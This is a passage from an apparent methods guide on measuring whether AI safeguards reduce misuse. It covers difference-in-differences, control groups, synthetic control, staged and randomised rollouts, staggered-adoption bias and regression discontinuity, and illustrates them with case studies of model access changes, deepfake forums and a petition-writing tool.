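When one provider applies a safeguard to all its users, other providers are usually a poor control, even though they are the obvious choice, because their users and their rules for counting misuse differ. Difference-in-differences may cancel out these differences if they are stable, but not if they change during the study. Suppose provider A deploys a misuse classifier and provider B is the control. If B then starts counting attempted misuse as well as completed misuse, its reported rate rises and A's classifier appears more effective than it was.

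Providers also change their own safeguards, often by a lot. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested 18 models on the same biological research prompts in its main comparison. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.3% of them and its successor, Opus 4.7, refused 76.6%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 3.8%. Difference-in-differences would remove the gap between Anthropic and Google if that gap were stable. But an analyst who used Anthropic as the "untreated" control while it replaced Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.7 would be comparing one safeguard change with another. Providers may also respond to the same scandal in the same month, and the estimate would then measure only the difference between their responses.

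Refusal rates can even move in opposite directions at different developers. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared older and newer models from four developers on fixed prompts. The newer GPT and Claude models produced far fewer default refusals, the Pixtral models slightly fewer, and the newer Qwen model somewhat more. The study measured model responses, not user behavior. Published studies that compare live misuse across AI providers before and after a safeguard change are hard to find, and this is one of the closer substitutes.

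Misuse can also move from the treated provider to the control provider, which makes the safeguard look more effective than it was. For example, after the model-sharing site CivitAI banned deepfakes of real people, about 5,000 deepfake models reportedly moved to its rival Hugging Face, according to *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025).

Having very few providers also makes the estimate more uncertain than sampling noise alone would. In the worked example, sampling noise gives the estimate of −7 a standard error of about 2.6, for a 95% interval of roughly −12 to −2. That interval doesn't account for events that shift a provider's overall rate, such as a viral post or a product launch. If each provider's normal month-to-month changes have a standard deviation of 3, the difference between two providers' changes has a standard deviation of about 4.2. A gap of 7 or more would then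 occur about one time in ten even without a safeguard. Collecting more conversations would not reduce this variation, because a provider-wide shock affects all of that provider's conversations.

Standard formulas work badly with a single treated unit because they estimate uncertainty partly from how much the treated units vary around their average, which is zero when there is only one. *Inference with few treated units* (2025) warns that conventional standard errors can be far too small when few units are treated, even if many are untreated. *Extensions for Inference in Difference-in-Differences with Few Treated Clusters* (Alvarez and Ferman, 2023) notes that the estimate also does not converge to the true effect as the control group grows, because the treated provider's own shock never averages out.

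### What a change of control did to one estimate

A study of Project Glasswing shows how much the choice of control group can matter. Under the project, Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026, giving it to a group of US organisations for defensive security work but not to the general public. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, counted the software vulnerabilities that 13 of these organisations disclosed each month. The main control group was 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from using any of its models.

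| Control | Months covered | Estimate (log points) | Approximate rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 267 Chinese firms | October 2025–September 2026 | 0.784 | 120% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms | October 2025–May 2026 | 0.339 | 40% |

The non-Chinese firms are more similar to the treated ones in size and in the disclosure rules they follow. But some of them may have gained access when Anthropic extended the project to roughly 150 more organisations on June 2, so Mosk ended that comparison in May. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 unnamed organisations at the launch. If any of the 26 were among them, the control group was partly treated and the 40% estimate is too low.

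The shorter window probably explains much of the gap between the estimates. In the comparison with the Chinese firms, the monthly estimates were 0.24 and 0.52 in the first two months of access and later reached 1.06. Estimating that comparison over the shorter window would separate the effect of the window from the effect of the control group.

The Chinese firms certainly had no access, but they are less similar to the treated firms. The 27 that Mosk identified by name each disclosed about five vulnerabilities a month, compared with 29 at a treated firm, and Chinese law restricts what they can publish. Mosk used the logarithm of the counts, so the design assumes equal proportional rather than absolute growth, which is sensible because the two groups' levels differ so much.

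Mosk's checks are mostly reassuring. A placebo launch one year earlier gave an estimate of −0.034. In the months before access, the differences from the reference month were jointly insignificant (p = 0.19). But they ranged from −0.48 to 0.03, and −0.48 is more than half the size of the main effect, so that test alone does not rule out an important difference in trends. Mosk also extended the data back to January 2024 and gave the treated firms their own trend. The treated firms were growing about 1.8% a month faster than the Chinese firms, but allowing for this reduced the estimate only to 0.687.

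With 13 treated firms, Mosk could also avoid relying on the usual standard errors. One method estimated the effect separately for each treated firm against all the Chinese firms, then tested whether the 13 estimates averaged zero, giving a p-value of 0.002. A study of one AI provider's safeguard could not use this method because it would have only one estimate.

The study's results on attacks depend on whether the outcome is a share or a count. The share of treated firms' vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms, from a base of 1.4%. But the number exploited within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month across all treated firms, with no significant change relative to the large non-Chinese firms. The share fell because the treated firms disclosed many more vulnerabilities that attackers were not using,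 much as a flag rate falls when ordinary users join a product.

### Other models, and other topics on the same model

Comparing two models from the same provider avoids differences between companies and often differences in counting rules. But users choose their model. A provider that adds a classifier only to its most capable model might use a weaker model as the control, but people with demanding projects, harmless or harmful, will tend to prefer the stronger one.

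In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) measured how much the choice of comparison matters, using GitHub pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that named the Claude model the developer had used. On seven Wednesdays in July and August 2026, developers merged 91.7% of the requests that named Opus 4.8 within a week, and 89.2% of those that named the more capable Fable 5. The gap of 2.6 percentage points was statistically significant. It shrank to 2.1 points among developers who used both models, and to 0.9 points within the same developer and project, where it was no longer significant. Most of the apparent advantage of Opus 4.8 therefore seems to come from who used it and on which projects.

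Difference-in-differences removes such gaps if they are stable, but a safeguard can change who uses each model. If a new classifier annoys security researchers and they switch to the weaker model, the mix of users changes in both groups. An analyst can avoid this by following the same accounts across all models and grouping them by the model they used before the change. This estimates the effect on people who started with the safeguarded model, whichever of the company's models they used afterward.

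Topics that a safeguard does not cover are often the best control, because the same people use the same product, see the same publicity and face the same price changes. Suppose A's classifier covers only biology, and the fall from 20 to 12 was in biology misuse. If fraud requests at A fell from 30 to 27 in the same month, the estimated effect is −8 − (−3) = −5.

Comparing biology misuse with fraud at A removes shocks that affected all of A, but not a decline in biology misuse across the industry. If A has figures from provider B, it can also subtract B's change in biology misuse relative to fraud. Suppose biology misuse at B fell by 1 while fraud rose by 1, a relative change of −2. Subtracting this from A's relative change of −5 gives a triple difference of −5 − (−2) = −3. This estimate requires only that, without the safeguard, biology misuse would have moved relative to fraud in the same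 way at both providers. It is noisier because it combines eight measured rates instead of four.

Researchers have used exemptions within a platform to form control groups. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, can cite ordinary Reddit communities but exclude those that Reddit labels as unsuitable for work. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) used the excluded communities as the control and estimated an effect of about 12% on comments. This control is attractive because the exclusion depended on Google's content policy, not on the communities' recent growth. However, the two groups of communities attract different people, so an unrelated trend in adult content could bias the estimate.

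A topic can serve as a control only if the change does not affect it. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) compared controversial with non-controversial posts to study Rating Impact, a scheme X introduced in October 2022 for the volunteers who write and rate its fact-checking notes. The gap in how often the two kinds of post received a note that volunteers rated helpful grew by 8.8 percentage points in the first 12 weeks. But the scheme applied to both kinds of post, so the 8.8 points measure how much more it affected one than the other. If it reduced helpful notes on both, the calculation would not show the shared loss.

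AI safeguards also spill over between topics. If a provider bans an account for biology misuse, that person's fraud requests stop too, so the safeguard lowers the number of requests in the control topic. Measuring requests before any account-level action reduces this problem. A user might also disguise a biology question as a chemistry one, which is less likely to affect the comparison if the control topic is distant from biology. The provider needs a fixed way of labelling topics, since a new biology classifier that also assigns the labels would change which conversations belong to each group.

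User groups can serve as controls when a rule unrelated to their behaviour determines who gets the safeguard. For example, a contract might require a provider to delay a classifier for business customers. If the provider instead exempts them because they rarely misuse the model, they and other users may already be following different trends.

### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for all users in June 2026 because a US export control order restricted access by foreign nationals and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Hua used the 19-day suspension, a shock that no user chose, to study whether a model with higher benchmark scores helps developers finish more work. Hua measured productivity rather than safety, but a study of a safeguard could use the same design.

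The treated group was 297 developers who had opened at least one public pull request naming Fable 5 during its first three days. The control group was 8,908 developers who had named Opus 4.8 and not Fable 5. Hua followed both through four phases:

| Phase | Dates in 2026 | Fable 5 available? | Share of the treated group's pull requests naming Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | May 26–June 9 | No | |
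| Release | June 9–12 | Yes | 82.3% |
| Suspension | June 15–30 | No | 0.9% |
| Return | July 2–15 | Yes | 26.9% |

The outcome was whether a developer's pull request was merged into the project's code within seven days. The statistical model adjusted for each developer's usual merge rate and for anything that affected all developers on a given day. Hua compared the suspension with the average of the two phases when Fable 5 was available.

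Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3. This is the effect of having access, and developers did not use the model for every pull request. The share of pull requests naming Fable 5 was on average 54 points higher in the phases with access than during the suspension. Dividing 1.4 by 0.54 gives an effect of about 2.7 points for pull requests that used the model, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0. The data rule out a large effect of access on the merge rate, but not a modest one.

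The placebo test compared the weeks before the release with the suspension. Nobody had Fable 5 in either period, so the difference should be close to zero. It was −2.6 points, with an interval from −6.2 to +1.1. This is compatible with parallel trends, but the placebo estimate is larger in magnitude than the estimated effect, and its interval allows for a drift of several points. A study this noisy cannot establish parallel trends closely enough to detect an effect of one or two points.

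To match the suspension's unusual timing, a confounder would have to affect Fable 5 users differently from Opus 4.8 users, begin around June 12 and reverse around July 1. A steady trend among early adopters would not follow this pattern, but it would not cancel out completely, because the release phase lasted three days and the return phase two weeks. When Hua allowed for a steady trend, the estimate was 1.6.

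The main outcome had little room to improve. Before the release, the treated group already merged 92.7% of its pull requests within a week. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, developers had merged 95% of their own, so the merge rate mostly reflects whether they were satisfied with their own work. A safeguard study would have the same problem if it measured refusals on requests that the old model already refused almost every time.

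The suspension also changed which work was visible. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, can credit Claude in a pull request. Among the treated developers, the share of requests with this credit fell from 16.5% in the release phase to 6.7% during the suspension. If developers moved easier or harder tasks to other tools, the remaining credited requests were no longer comparable with the earlier ones. Hua repeated the analysis on all of these developers' pull requests, credited or not, and got +0.5 points, with an interval from −2.3 to +3.3. Access accounted for little actual use of Fable 5 in that larger set, so the result is more useful for checking the effect's direction than for estimating its size.

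A control group can also be suitable for one outcome but not another. Hua had hoped to compare the number of pull requests developers opened. The treated group's daily average was 4.8 before the release and 5.0 during the suspension, but in a sample of the control group the average fell from 6.5 to 4.1, which Hua links to how the sample was chosen. Difference-in-differences would have shown a 33% gap between two periods when nobody had the model, so Hua was right not to use it for this outcome.

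Misuse during the same episode would be harder to study, because the jailbreak report behind the export order could easily affect how many people try to misuse the model, while it has little to do with whether developers merge their code. Anthropic could still learn from the withdrawal by following accounts that had sent harmful cyber requests to Fable 5, checking whether they sent them to Opus 4.8 instead, and comparing them with accounts that had used Opus 4.8 throughout.

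Fable 5's return on July 1 is less useful because the model came back with the new cyber classifier. A change in misuse on that date would combine the effect of regaining the model with the effect of the classifier. Anthropic also announced a programme that invited security researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks for Fable 5. Their attempts would look like misuse in the logs, and would probably increase just as the classifier arrived.

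Comparing topics would separate some of these effects. Users regained access to Fable 5 for biology and cyber requests at the same time, but the new classifier applied only to cyber requests, and Anthropic did not update the biology classifier until August. The analyst could compare the change in completed cyber misuse between June 9–12 and early July with the change in biology misuse among the same accounts. The three days of data from June would be noisy, and the programme for security researchers would still affect only cyber requests. Anthropic could exclude the accounts it knew belonged to participants, but it would miss participants who never submitted anything.

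### Synthetic control and the deepfake forums

Sometimes no single topic or provider tracks the treated one well, but a mixture does. A synthetic control is a weighted average of untreated series, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. The analyst chooses the weights so that the average matches the treated series as closely as possible before the change.

For example, suppose a treated forum has 100 posts a week and two untreated forums have 60 and 140. Weighting each untreated forum by one half gives a synthetic forum with 100. If the untreated forums later have 66 and 150 posts, the synthetic forum has 108. If the treated forum then has 130, the estimated effect is +22 posts a week. A real study would match many weeks, because matching a single number is easy and gives little evidence that the synthetic forum is a good comparison.

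*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) uses this method to study two events. On April 28, 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. A week later MrDeepfakes, a large site for deepfake pornography, closed after a service provider cut it off. Because the events were so close together, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treated them as one intervention.

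The study counted weekly posts from November 2024 to September 2025 on 4chan and on two other sites, which it calls Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors. The treated series came from the sections most likely to contain deepfakes, and the comparison series came from other sexually explicit sections of the same site. The study also counted newly active contributors on two of the sites. 4chan has no deepfake section, so the study used a board for requests. In a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from that board, 86.1% were labelled as requests for deepfakes.

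To judge whether a gap was unusual, they repeated the analysis for each comparison section as if it had been the treated one. They then ranked the sections by how much worse the synthetic control fitted after the event than before it. If the section that was actually treated ranks first out of 27, the p-value is 1/27, or 0.037.

| Site and section | Outcome | Average weekly gap | Rank | p-value |
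|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and AI | Posts | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, fakes and AI | New contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, AI-generated | New contributors | +11 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
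| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the shutdown mainly moved activity to other sites instead of suppressing it. The results are good evidence that deepfake activity did not collapse on these three sites, but weaker evidence that the two events caused the increases.

On Website A, posts began to rise above the synthetic control in mid-March, and the gap was clear by mid-April, before the House vote. Users may have anticipated the law, but the UK's Online Safety Act also had a compliance deadline on March 16. When Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro moved the start date to that deadline, the average gap was similar, at 763 posts a week, and the measure of misfit they used for ranking rose from 79 to 635. They present this as a sign that the result is robust, but acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of the two laws.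 These results also suggest that something was already raising activity before the events under study.

The growth of AI image tools may explain some of the rise. The comparison sections hold mostly ordinary pornography, so they would not capture rapid growth in AI-generated images generally. Relocation from MrDeepfakes alone seems too small to explain the rise. An earlier study counted 48,734 posts there over roughly seven years, or about 130 a week, while Website A alone gained 737 a week. MrDeepfakes may have been much busier near the end, but its former users would still have had to post far more than before.

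Website B's results also fit this explanation. Posts rose in the AI-generated section, which can include images of people who do not exist, but did not rise detectably in the fakes section, which is closer to deepfakes. The site had introduced the AI-generated label only recently, so some of the rise may come from users adopting it. Most of the increase came after mid-June, weeks after both events.

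A 4chan outage from April 14 to 25 ended three days before the vote. It affected the comparison boards too, but the boards may have recovered at different speeds. The p-value of 0.100 is the lowest possible with ten series, so the paper marks it as significant even though it is above the usual 5% threshold.

An AI provider could use the same method to study a biology classifier, building the synthetic control from its own weekly data on misuse in dozens of topics that the classifier does not cover. It would leave out any topics that biology misusers are likely to switch to. The lowest possible p-value would be 0.05 with 19 comparison topics, but 0.20 in a study that compared one AI provider with four competitors, however large the effect.

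## Staged rollouts

A provider that introduces a safeguard to some users before others creates a control group, because the users still waiting can show what would have happened without it. Providers can start with a small percentage of traffic and then cover everyone, sometimes within two days, as with the GPT-4o update. They can also stage a change by subscription, as X did when it restricted Grok's image generation for non-paying users first, or start with a vetted group, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview and OpenAI did with Astra's advanced cybersecurity uses.

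OpenAI rolled out ChatGPT's age prediction by product and region. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the account's age and the times of day it is active. ChatGPT then limits content such as graphic violence and sexual role play for accounts that seem to belong to minors. OpenAI began the rollout on its consumer plans in January 2026 but delayed it in the EU by some weeks because of "regional requirements", so EU accounts could have served as a control group during the delay.

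### Who goes first

Providers usually choose the rollout order for convenience or to limit risk, and either basis can make the early group unusual. For example, vetted customers probably misuse a model less than the public does. If a provider starts with the product where misuse has just peaked, regression to the mean will make the safeguard look effective.

Users who choose their own start date can differ even more. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used a software company's telemetry to study 451 developers who adopted AI coding tools at different times and 113 who never did. Before adoption, the early adopters were already submitting nearly two standard deviations more code changes than their colleagues. The study therefore compared each developer's output with their own earlier output and subtracted the change among developers whose AI use stayed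 the same. This comparison still assumes parallel trends.

When people are treated is sometimes closer to random than who is treated. *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs* (Roth and Sant'Anna, 2021) cites a study of closures of US social security offices. Some characteristics of an office predicted whether it would close, but none consistently predicted when. Comparing early closures with later ones was therefore more convincing than comparing closed offices with those that stayed open. Similarly, a provider could compare early recipients of a safeguard with late ones, leaving out customers who never receive it.

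### Randomising the order

A provider can eventually give everyone a safeguard and still get a sound comparison if it randomizes the order in which they receive it. Medical researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial. *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials* (Kenny, Voldal and colleagues, 2021) notes that the design suits treatments that researchers consider unethical to withhold entirely or that they cannot introduce everywhere at once.

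Suppose a provider divides its accounts at random into four groups and switches on a new classifier for one more group every four weeks. In weeks 1 to 4, group 1 has the classifier and the other three groups are the control. The control is groups 3 and 4 in weeks 5 to 8, and only group 4 in weeks 9 to 12. From week 13 every account has the classifier, so there is no control group. By then the provider has compared treated and untreated accounts for 12 weeks, and it can see whether the effect on group 1 grew or faded.

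Roth and Sant'Anna point out that random timing is a stronger assumption than parallel trends, but a provider can make it true by randomizing the start dates. They also assume that nobody reacts to the safeguard before their own start date, which could fail if the provider announces the schedule.

Random timing also lets the analyst choose how much to adjust for earlier differences:

estimate = gap after the start − β × gap before the start

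Difference-in-differences sets β, the weight on the earlier difference between the groups, to 1. Suppose group 1 had 22 cases of misuse per 100,000 accounts before the rollout started and the others had 20, and afterwards the rates are 12 and 19. With β at 1 the estimate is −7 − 2 = −9, and with β at 0 it is −7. Both methods are right on average if the rollout order was random, so Roth and Sant'Anna choose the β that gives the least noisy estimate. This β is larger when past misuse predicts later misuse well.

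Roth and Sant'Anna applied this method to a training course that Chicago police officers took in random order. The original study had found large falls in complaints and in the use of force, but they found a statistical error in it. A corrected analysis, written with the original researchers, found no significant effect on complaints but could not rule out a reduction of up to 33%. The new method lowered that upper limit to 13%.

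Randomising works much better with many units. If a provider randomly picks one of four regions to wait, the lowest possible p-value is 0.25. If it picks four regions out of eight, there are 70 possible draws, so the lowest possible p-value is about 0.014.

### The Change.org writing tool

The petition website Change.org offers an AI tool that drafts a petition from a short description. It released the tool in the United States, Britain and Canada in October 2023, eleven weeks before releasing it in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) used the delay to estimate the effect of access to the tool. The researchers attribute the delay mainly to internal logistics, so the performance of Australian petitions was probably not the reason for it.

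The main analysis uses 279,131 petitions to compare 65 weeks before anyone had the tool with the 11 weeks when only Australia lacked it. It leaves out the 26 weeks in between, when Change.org was running A/B tests and outsiders could not tell who had access.

| Outcome | Typical value before | Estimated effect of access | 95% interval, errors grouped by country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length | 110 words | +54 words | 39 to 68 |
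| Median reading level | US grade 8 | +1.5 grades | 1.3 to 1.7 |
| Lexical diversity (scale of 0 to 1) | 0.80 | +0.049 | 0.042 to 0.055 |
| Petitions with a comment within 30 days | 35% | −2.5 points | −8.3 to +3.3 |
| Petitions with at least 10 signatures | 39% | −5.3 points | −11.6 to +1.0 |

The average similarity between petitions also rose by 0.056, from a base of 0.240. Raters scored petitions from the period with AI access higher on writing quality and persuasiveness, but those petitions did not attract more support.

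The estimated effects on petition text are convincing. They remain when the "before" period is shortened, when very short petitions are included, and when each treated country is compared separately with Australia. A synthetic control that adds New Zealand and India gives similar results, and a placebo launch in October 2022 shows no significant effect. Australia's later launch also provided a replication. The share of petition titles containing "implement" jumped from under 1% to 4–5% in the first three countries in October, and the same jump occurred in Australia when the tool launched there around December.

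The evidence that the tool reduced support for petitions is weaker. The fall in petitions reaching 10 signatures is significant when standard errors are clustered by month (p = 0.001) but not when they are clustered by country (p = 0.074). Clustering by month does not account for something that affected Australia throughout the eleven weeks. Clustering by country does, but Corpus and colleagues warn that with only four countries this produces significant results too often, so the 0.074 may be too low.

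Across the four countries combined, the share of petitions reaching 10 signatures fell by only about 2 points, from 39% to 37%. Much of the estimated 5-point fall therefore probably comes from a rise in Australia, which produced only about 200 petitions a week. An analysis that adjusts for characteristics of the petitions and their writers finds no clear change in either outcome, although the tool may have affected some of those characteristics.

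Corpus and colleagues also followed 4,611 people who wrote more than one petition. Second petitions were 39% longer than first petitions among people who gained access to the tool in between, and 6% longer among people who had no access for either. The odds of receiving a comment fell by 25% in the first group and 17% in the second, but this difference is not statistically significant. The study supports the conclusion that the tool brought no large improvement, but it does not establish that the tool did harm.

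These estimates measure the effect of access, not use. In the last full week before Australia got the tool, a classifier labelled 68% of petitions in the other three countries and 28% of those in Australia as AI-generated. Some Australians were probably using outside tools such as ChatGPT, and some of the labels were false positives.

### The same delay for a safeguard

OpenAI could study age prediction in the same way, by comparing changes in EU accounts with changes elsewhere during the weeks when the EU did not yet have it. But averaging over all accounts would hide most of the effect if the system moves only a small share of them into the teen version.

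OpenAI could shadow run the age predictor in the EU, recording which accounts it would have moved to the under-18 protections without moving them, and compare those accounts with the ones it moved in other regions. But the regional requirements behind the delay might rule this out. Users who said at sign-up that they were under 18 are a useful placebo group because they already had the protections. If sensitive replies to these users also declined in regions outside the EU, something other than age prediction was probably responsible.

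A second policy change could bias the comparison. Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing to allow adult content at the time. If OpenAI allowed it outside the EU during the gap, requests for sexual content there could rise for reasons unrelated to age prediction. Studying violent content or dangerous viral challenges instead would reduce this risk. As on Change.org, a change in the text may not change outcomes, so OpenAI would also need to measure harm to teenagers.

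### When start dates differ

The Change.org analysis stops before Australia got the tool, so it never uses a treated country as a control. Many studies continue after the later groups start treatment, and the usual regression can then give badly wrong results.

Suppose that without a safeguard, misuse in each of two regions would stay at 20 cases per 100,000 conversations. The early region gets the safeguard in month 2 and the late region in month 3. The effect grows over time, perhaps because the provider takes time to ban the accounts it catches.

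| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early region | 20 | 18 | 14 |
| Late region | 20 | 20 | 18 |

The effect in the early region is −2 at first and −6 a month later, and the initial effect in the late region is −2. These three effects average −3.3.

Between months 1 and 2, misuse falls by 2 in the early region and stays the same in the late region, so difference-in-differences correctly gives −2. Between months 2 and 3, misuse falls by 2 in the late region and by 4 in the early region. An analyst who uses the early region as the control gets −2 − (−4) = +2, as if the safeguard had increased misuse. The early region is a bad control because the safeguard's effect there is still growing.

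Analysts usually combine all such comparisons in a two-way fixed effects regression:

Y = group effect + period effect + β × treated + error

"Treated" is 1 once a group has the safeguard and 0 before that. With two regions and three months, β is the average of the two comparisons, (−2 + 2)/2 = 0, so the regression finds no effect at all. de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2021), in *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, show how this β weights the three true effects:

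β = (early, month 2) + ½ × (late, month 3) − ½ × (early, month 3) = −2 − 1 + 3 = 0

The early region's later effect has a negative weight, so a larger long-run reduction in misuse makes the safeguard look worse. If that effect were −8 instead of −6, β would be +1 even though the safeguard reduced misuse wherever it ran. *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (2018), one of the original papers on the problem, finds that negative weights are most likely for groups treated early. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille found that 26 of 100 highly cited articles in the *American Economic Review* had used this type of regression.

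A fading effect causes the opposite error. If each region's effect starts at −6 and the early region's shrinks to −2 as workarounds spread, β is −6 − 3 + 1 = −8, larger in magnitude than any true effect. The negative weights cause bias only when a region's effect changes over time, as the effects of safeguards usually do. The effect changed even in the study by He and colleagues, where developers' output rose by about 12% at first and then kept growing with use.

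Randomising the order does not solve this problem. Kenny and colleagues derive the weights for the standard stepped-wedge model, which assumes that a treatment reaches its full effect immediately. With four groups that differ moderately from one another, their formula gives weights of 0.9, 0.3, −0.05 and −0.15 to the effects in the first to fourth periods after a group starts. A safeguard with effects of −1, −2, −8 and −12 would get an estimate of +0.7, which has the wrong sign. The analyst also has to decide whether the effect depends on the time since the start or on the calendar date, as it would if a new jailbreak appeared in a particular month. *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary* (Lee, 2024) finds that confusing the two can also reverse the sign.

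The remedy is to compare newly treated groups only with groups that have not yet started. Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, estimate a separate effect for each starting group in each period. Their main results use groups that are never treated, but they note that groups still waiting can take their place when everyone is treated in the end. The simplest version is:

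effect on group g in month t = change in g since the month before its start − change over the same months in groups still untreated in month t

The analyst then averages these effects using weights that suit the question, such as group size. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) uses this method to study open-source projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor at different dates.

In the example, the method correctly gives −2 for the early region in month 2. It gives no estimate for month 3 because both regions have been treated by then. If a third region stayed untreated at 20 cases throughout, the method would recover both the −6 and the late region's −2. The ordinary regression would also improve, but its β would be −2 because it would give the −6 zero weight. A provider that wants to measure long-term effects should therefore keep the last group untreated long enough to serve as a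 control.

*When can we get away with using the two-way fixed effects regression?* (2025) notes that these methods are less precise than the ordinary regression. It proposes tests for whether effects develop differently in groups with different start dates, a difference that would make the regression unreliable. *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data* (2023) argues that negative weights do not necessarily rule out the regression, since the parallel trends assumption is often only approximately true. A safeguard's effect is likely to change over time, however, so the comparison with untreated groups should be the main estimate.

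### Short stages, halted rollouts and users who move

Engineers often stage a rollout over hours or days to catch faults, but that is too short to measure the effect on rare misuse. Suppose a product has a million conversations a week, and a new classifier runs on a random 5% of them for one day, or about 7,100 conversations. If 20 in every 100,000 conversations are harmful without the classifier, the provider would expect 1.4 harmful conversations in that sample, or 0.7 if the classifier halved misuse. A day is still long enough to notice a serious fault. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.5% of conversations instead of 0.05%, there would be about 36 false alarms instead of 4.

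Detecting the halving with 80% power would take about 12 days at 5% of traffic but three or four days at 50%, assuming perfect labels and independent conversations. A provider that has time for only one long stage should therefore usually pause halfway through the rollout rather than at the start.

Stopping rollouts when early results look bad creates another bias. Suppose a provider tries many safeguards that have no effect on misuse. It measures each one in a first stage with a standard error of 3 cases per 100,000, and continues only if misuse appears to fall. Among the rollouts it completes, misuse will appear to fall by an average of 2.4 cases per 100,000 in the first stage, entirely by chance. The provider can avoid this bias by estimating the effect only from later groups, whose data did not affect the decision to continue. It should also report the rollouts it stopped.

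Withdrawing a safeguard also complicates the analysis. Callaway and Sant'Anna assume that a group stays treated once treatment starts. de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille describe a method that allows groups to stop treatment, but it can be biased if the treatment has lasting effects. For example, someone who found a workaround during the first stage will still know it after the provider switches the classifier off.

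Users also move between groups. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that an account can move into the teen version when its prediction changes, and that adults can leave by verifying their age with a selfie or an identity document. The adults who remain will tend to be those unwilling or unable to verify. Comparing whoever is in the teen version each month would therefore mix the effect of the protections with changes in who is in the group. As with users who switch models, the analyst should keep each account in the group it belonged to just before the rollout.

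A safeguard can look more effective than it is when people avoid it by appearing to be in another region. Suppose two equally large regions each have 20 cases of misuse per 100,000 conversations, and one gets a safeguard that halves the misuse it covers. If the people responsible for 2 of the treated region's 20 cases use a VPN to appear to be in the other region, the logs will contain 9 cases for the treated region and 22 for the other. The apparent effect is −13, but people in the treated region still cause 11 cases, so the true effect is −9. Grouping accounts by where they were active before the rollout would correct this for existing accounts, but not for people who open new ones.

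## Score cut-offs and chance variation in existing logs

The designs covered so far require a provider to change something for at least some users. But the logs of a safeguard that has run unchanged for months also contain usable comparisons, because safeguards sometimes treat near-identical requests differently. A classifier blocks a request that scores just above its cut-off and allows one that scores just below. A model can refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another, because language models choose their words partly at random.

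### Just above and just below the cut-off

Suppose a provider blocks requests that a misuse classifier scores at 0.80 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1. A request that scores 0.81 probably differs very little from one that scores 0.79, but the provider blocks only the first. A regression discontinuity design compares what users do next when their requests score just above or just below the cut-off. It assumes that, without the block, later behaviour would change smoothly as scores cross 0.80.

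Analysts fit one line to the cases below the cut-off and another to the cases above it, then measure the gap between the two lines at 0.80. Simply comparing the average on each side would be misleading, because people whose requests score higher tend to send more harmful requests later anyway. Cases nearer the cut-off count more. In a common weighting, a case's weight falls steadily from 1 at the cut-off to 0 at the edge of a chosen window. Widening the window adds cases and makes the estimate less noisy, but it also brings in requests that are less alike.

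The cut-off rarely decides everything. The model may refuse some requests below it on its own, and the provider may exempt verified researchers above it. For example:

| | Just below 0.80 | Just above 0.80 | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests blocked | 10% | 70% | +60 points |
| Users who send another harmful request within a week | 30% | 24% | −6 points |

The requests near the cut-off are then of three kinds. The provider would block 10% of them on either side and let 30% through on either side. It blocks the remaining 60% only if they score at least 0.80. Crossing the cut-off changes nothing for the first two kinds, so the whole fall of 6 points must come from the 60%. If a block changes the share of those users who offend again by d points, then 0.6 × d = −6, and d is −10. In general:

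effect of a block at the cut-off = jump in the outcome / jump in the chance of a block

This version is called a fuzzy regression discontinuity. It estimates the average effect on requests whose treatment depends on the cut-off, and it assumes that crossing the cut-off affects outcomes only by making a block more likely. If a score above 0.80 also sends the account to a human reviewer, the estimated effect of the block also includes the effect of the review.

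*Effects of algorithmic flagging on fairness* (2020) used a regression discontinuity design on Wikipedia, where software flags edits for moderators when a machine-learning score passes one of several arbitrarily chosen cut-offs. With this design, researchers don't have to experiment on users without their consent.

### Deleted comments on Facebook

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) applied the fuzzy design to Facebook's classifier for violence and incitement. The data cover 412 million public English comments posted by 1.3 million adult US users from June to August 2022.

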